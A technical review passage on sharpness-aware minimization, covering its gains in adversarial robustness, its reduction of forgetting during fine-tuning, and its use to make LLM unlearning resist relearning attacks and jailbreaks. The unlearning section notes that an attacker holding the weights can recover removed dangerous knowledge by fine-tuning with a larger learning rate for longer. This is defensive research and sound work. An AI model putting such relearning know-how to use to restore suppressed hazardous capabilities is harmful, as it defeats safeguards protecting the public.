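The paper's headline gain on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, uses Adam as the baseline. Against SGD, the gain is 14 points. The gain also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for the 18-layer network but only 2.4 for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a vision transformer.

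Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness, but mild adversarial training is a strong alternative. With an ℓ2 budget of 16/255, it reached 74.3% clean and 57.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than that of SAM at ρ = 0.4 and its robust accuracy was more than twice as high, though ten-step PGD takes several times as much computation as SAM. Weight perturbations work better when added to input perturbations than when used alone. AWP, which uses both, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%.

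Their theory predicts a much smaller effect. In a linear model with one reliable feature and many weak ones, adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), where η is the average strength of a weak feature. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ². When ε is half of η, adversarial training doubles the weight, while SAM with ρ = 0.1 raises it by 0.7%. The theory correctly predicts the direction of SAM's effect but cannot explain gains of 10 or 20 points.

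### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights directly, so it is closer than an input attack to the weight perturbations SAM trains against. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ from a point where the gradient of the original loss is nearly zero, that loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is its Hessian. Lower curvature along Δ should therefore mean less forgetting.

Watts and colleagues tested this with more than 80 pretraining runs. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter language model on 192 billion tokens (word pieces) and fine-tuned it on program code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction was also lower with SAM. SAM used twice the computation, but giving AdamW the same computation to train on more data might not have matched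 SAM's result, because longer pretraining with AdamW led to a larger rise in pretraining loss during fine-tuning. The rise was also smaller with SAM when both models had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning.

Using SAM only near the end of pretraining avoids most of the added computation. Watts and colleagues took a model with about a billion parameters, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more, once with SAM and once without. The second backpropagation on those 50 billion tokens adds about 1% to the computation of the whole pretraining run. The SAM version scored slightly lower on benchmarks at first, 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another, and 35% less after instruction training. It also lost 40% less when the weights were rounded to four bits. The paper is inconsistent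 about a fourth fine-tuning set, of music data, where the results section reports an improvement and the conclusion reports none.

Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final phase of learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting, without SAM's extra passes. The AdamW baseline used the learning rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so an AdamW run tuned to limit forgetting would probably narrow SAM's lead. For SAM throughout training, *Temperon* (2026) aims for the same quality in a third less time, which would still take about a third longer than ordinary training if SAM doubles the time.

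Unlearning uses the same idea for the opposite purpose. It trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as dangerous technical information, but an attacker may restore that knowledge by fine-tuning on a few examples. Let F(w) measure how much of the knowledge the model still has. Sharpness-aware unlearning minimizes

max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of F(w + e)

together with a loss that preserves the model's other abilities. SAM's perturbation step is then a one-step imitation of the attacker. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that SAM was particularly effective against relearning among several ways of smoothing the loss, and that it also helped against jailbreaking prompts. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the approach to models that describe images, to stop fine-tuning from bringing back hallucinations. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) brings SAM to reinforcement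 learning for reasoning and calls itself the first use of SAM after a language model's pretraining, although the unlearning work came earlier.

How long such protection lasts depends on how far the weights move. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* argues that local flatness is enough against fine-tuning, because the weights tend to stay in the basin around the pretrained model, whereas an attacker who changes the input can search much more widely. This is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, but someone who has the weights and wants to recover the knowledge can move them further by choosing a larger learning rate and training for longer. In the quadratic approximation, doubling the distance quadruples the change in loss.

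The two uses may also conflict. If pretraining with SAM makes a model slower to forget, the model could retain dangerous knowledge as firmly as useful knowledge, which would make later unlearning harder.
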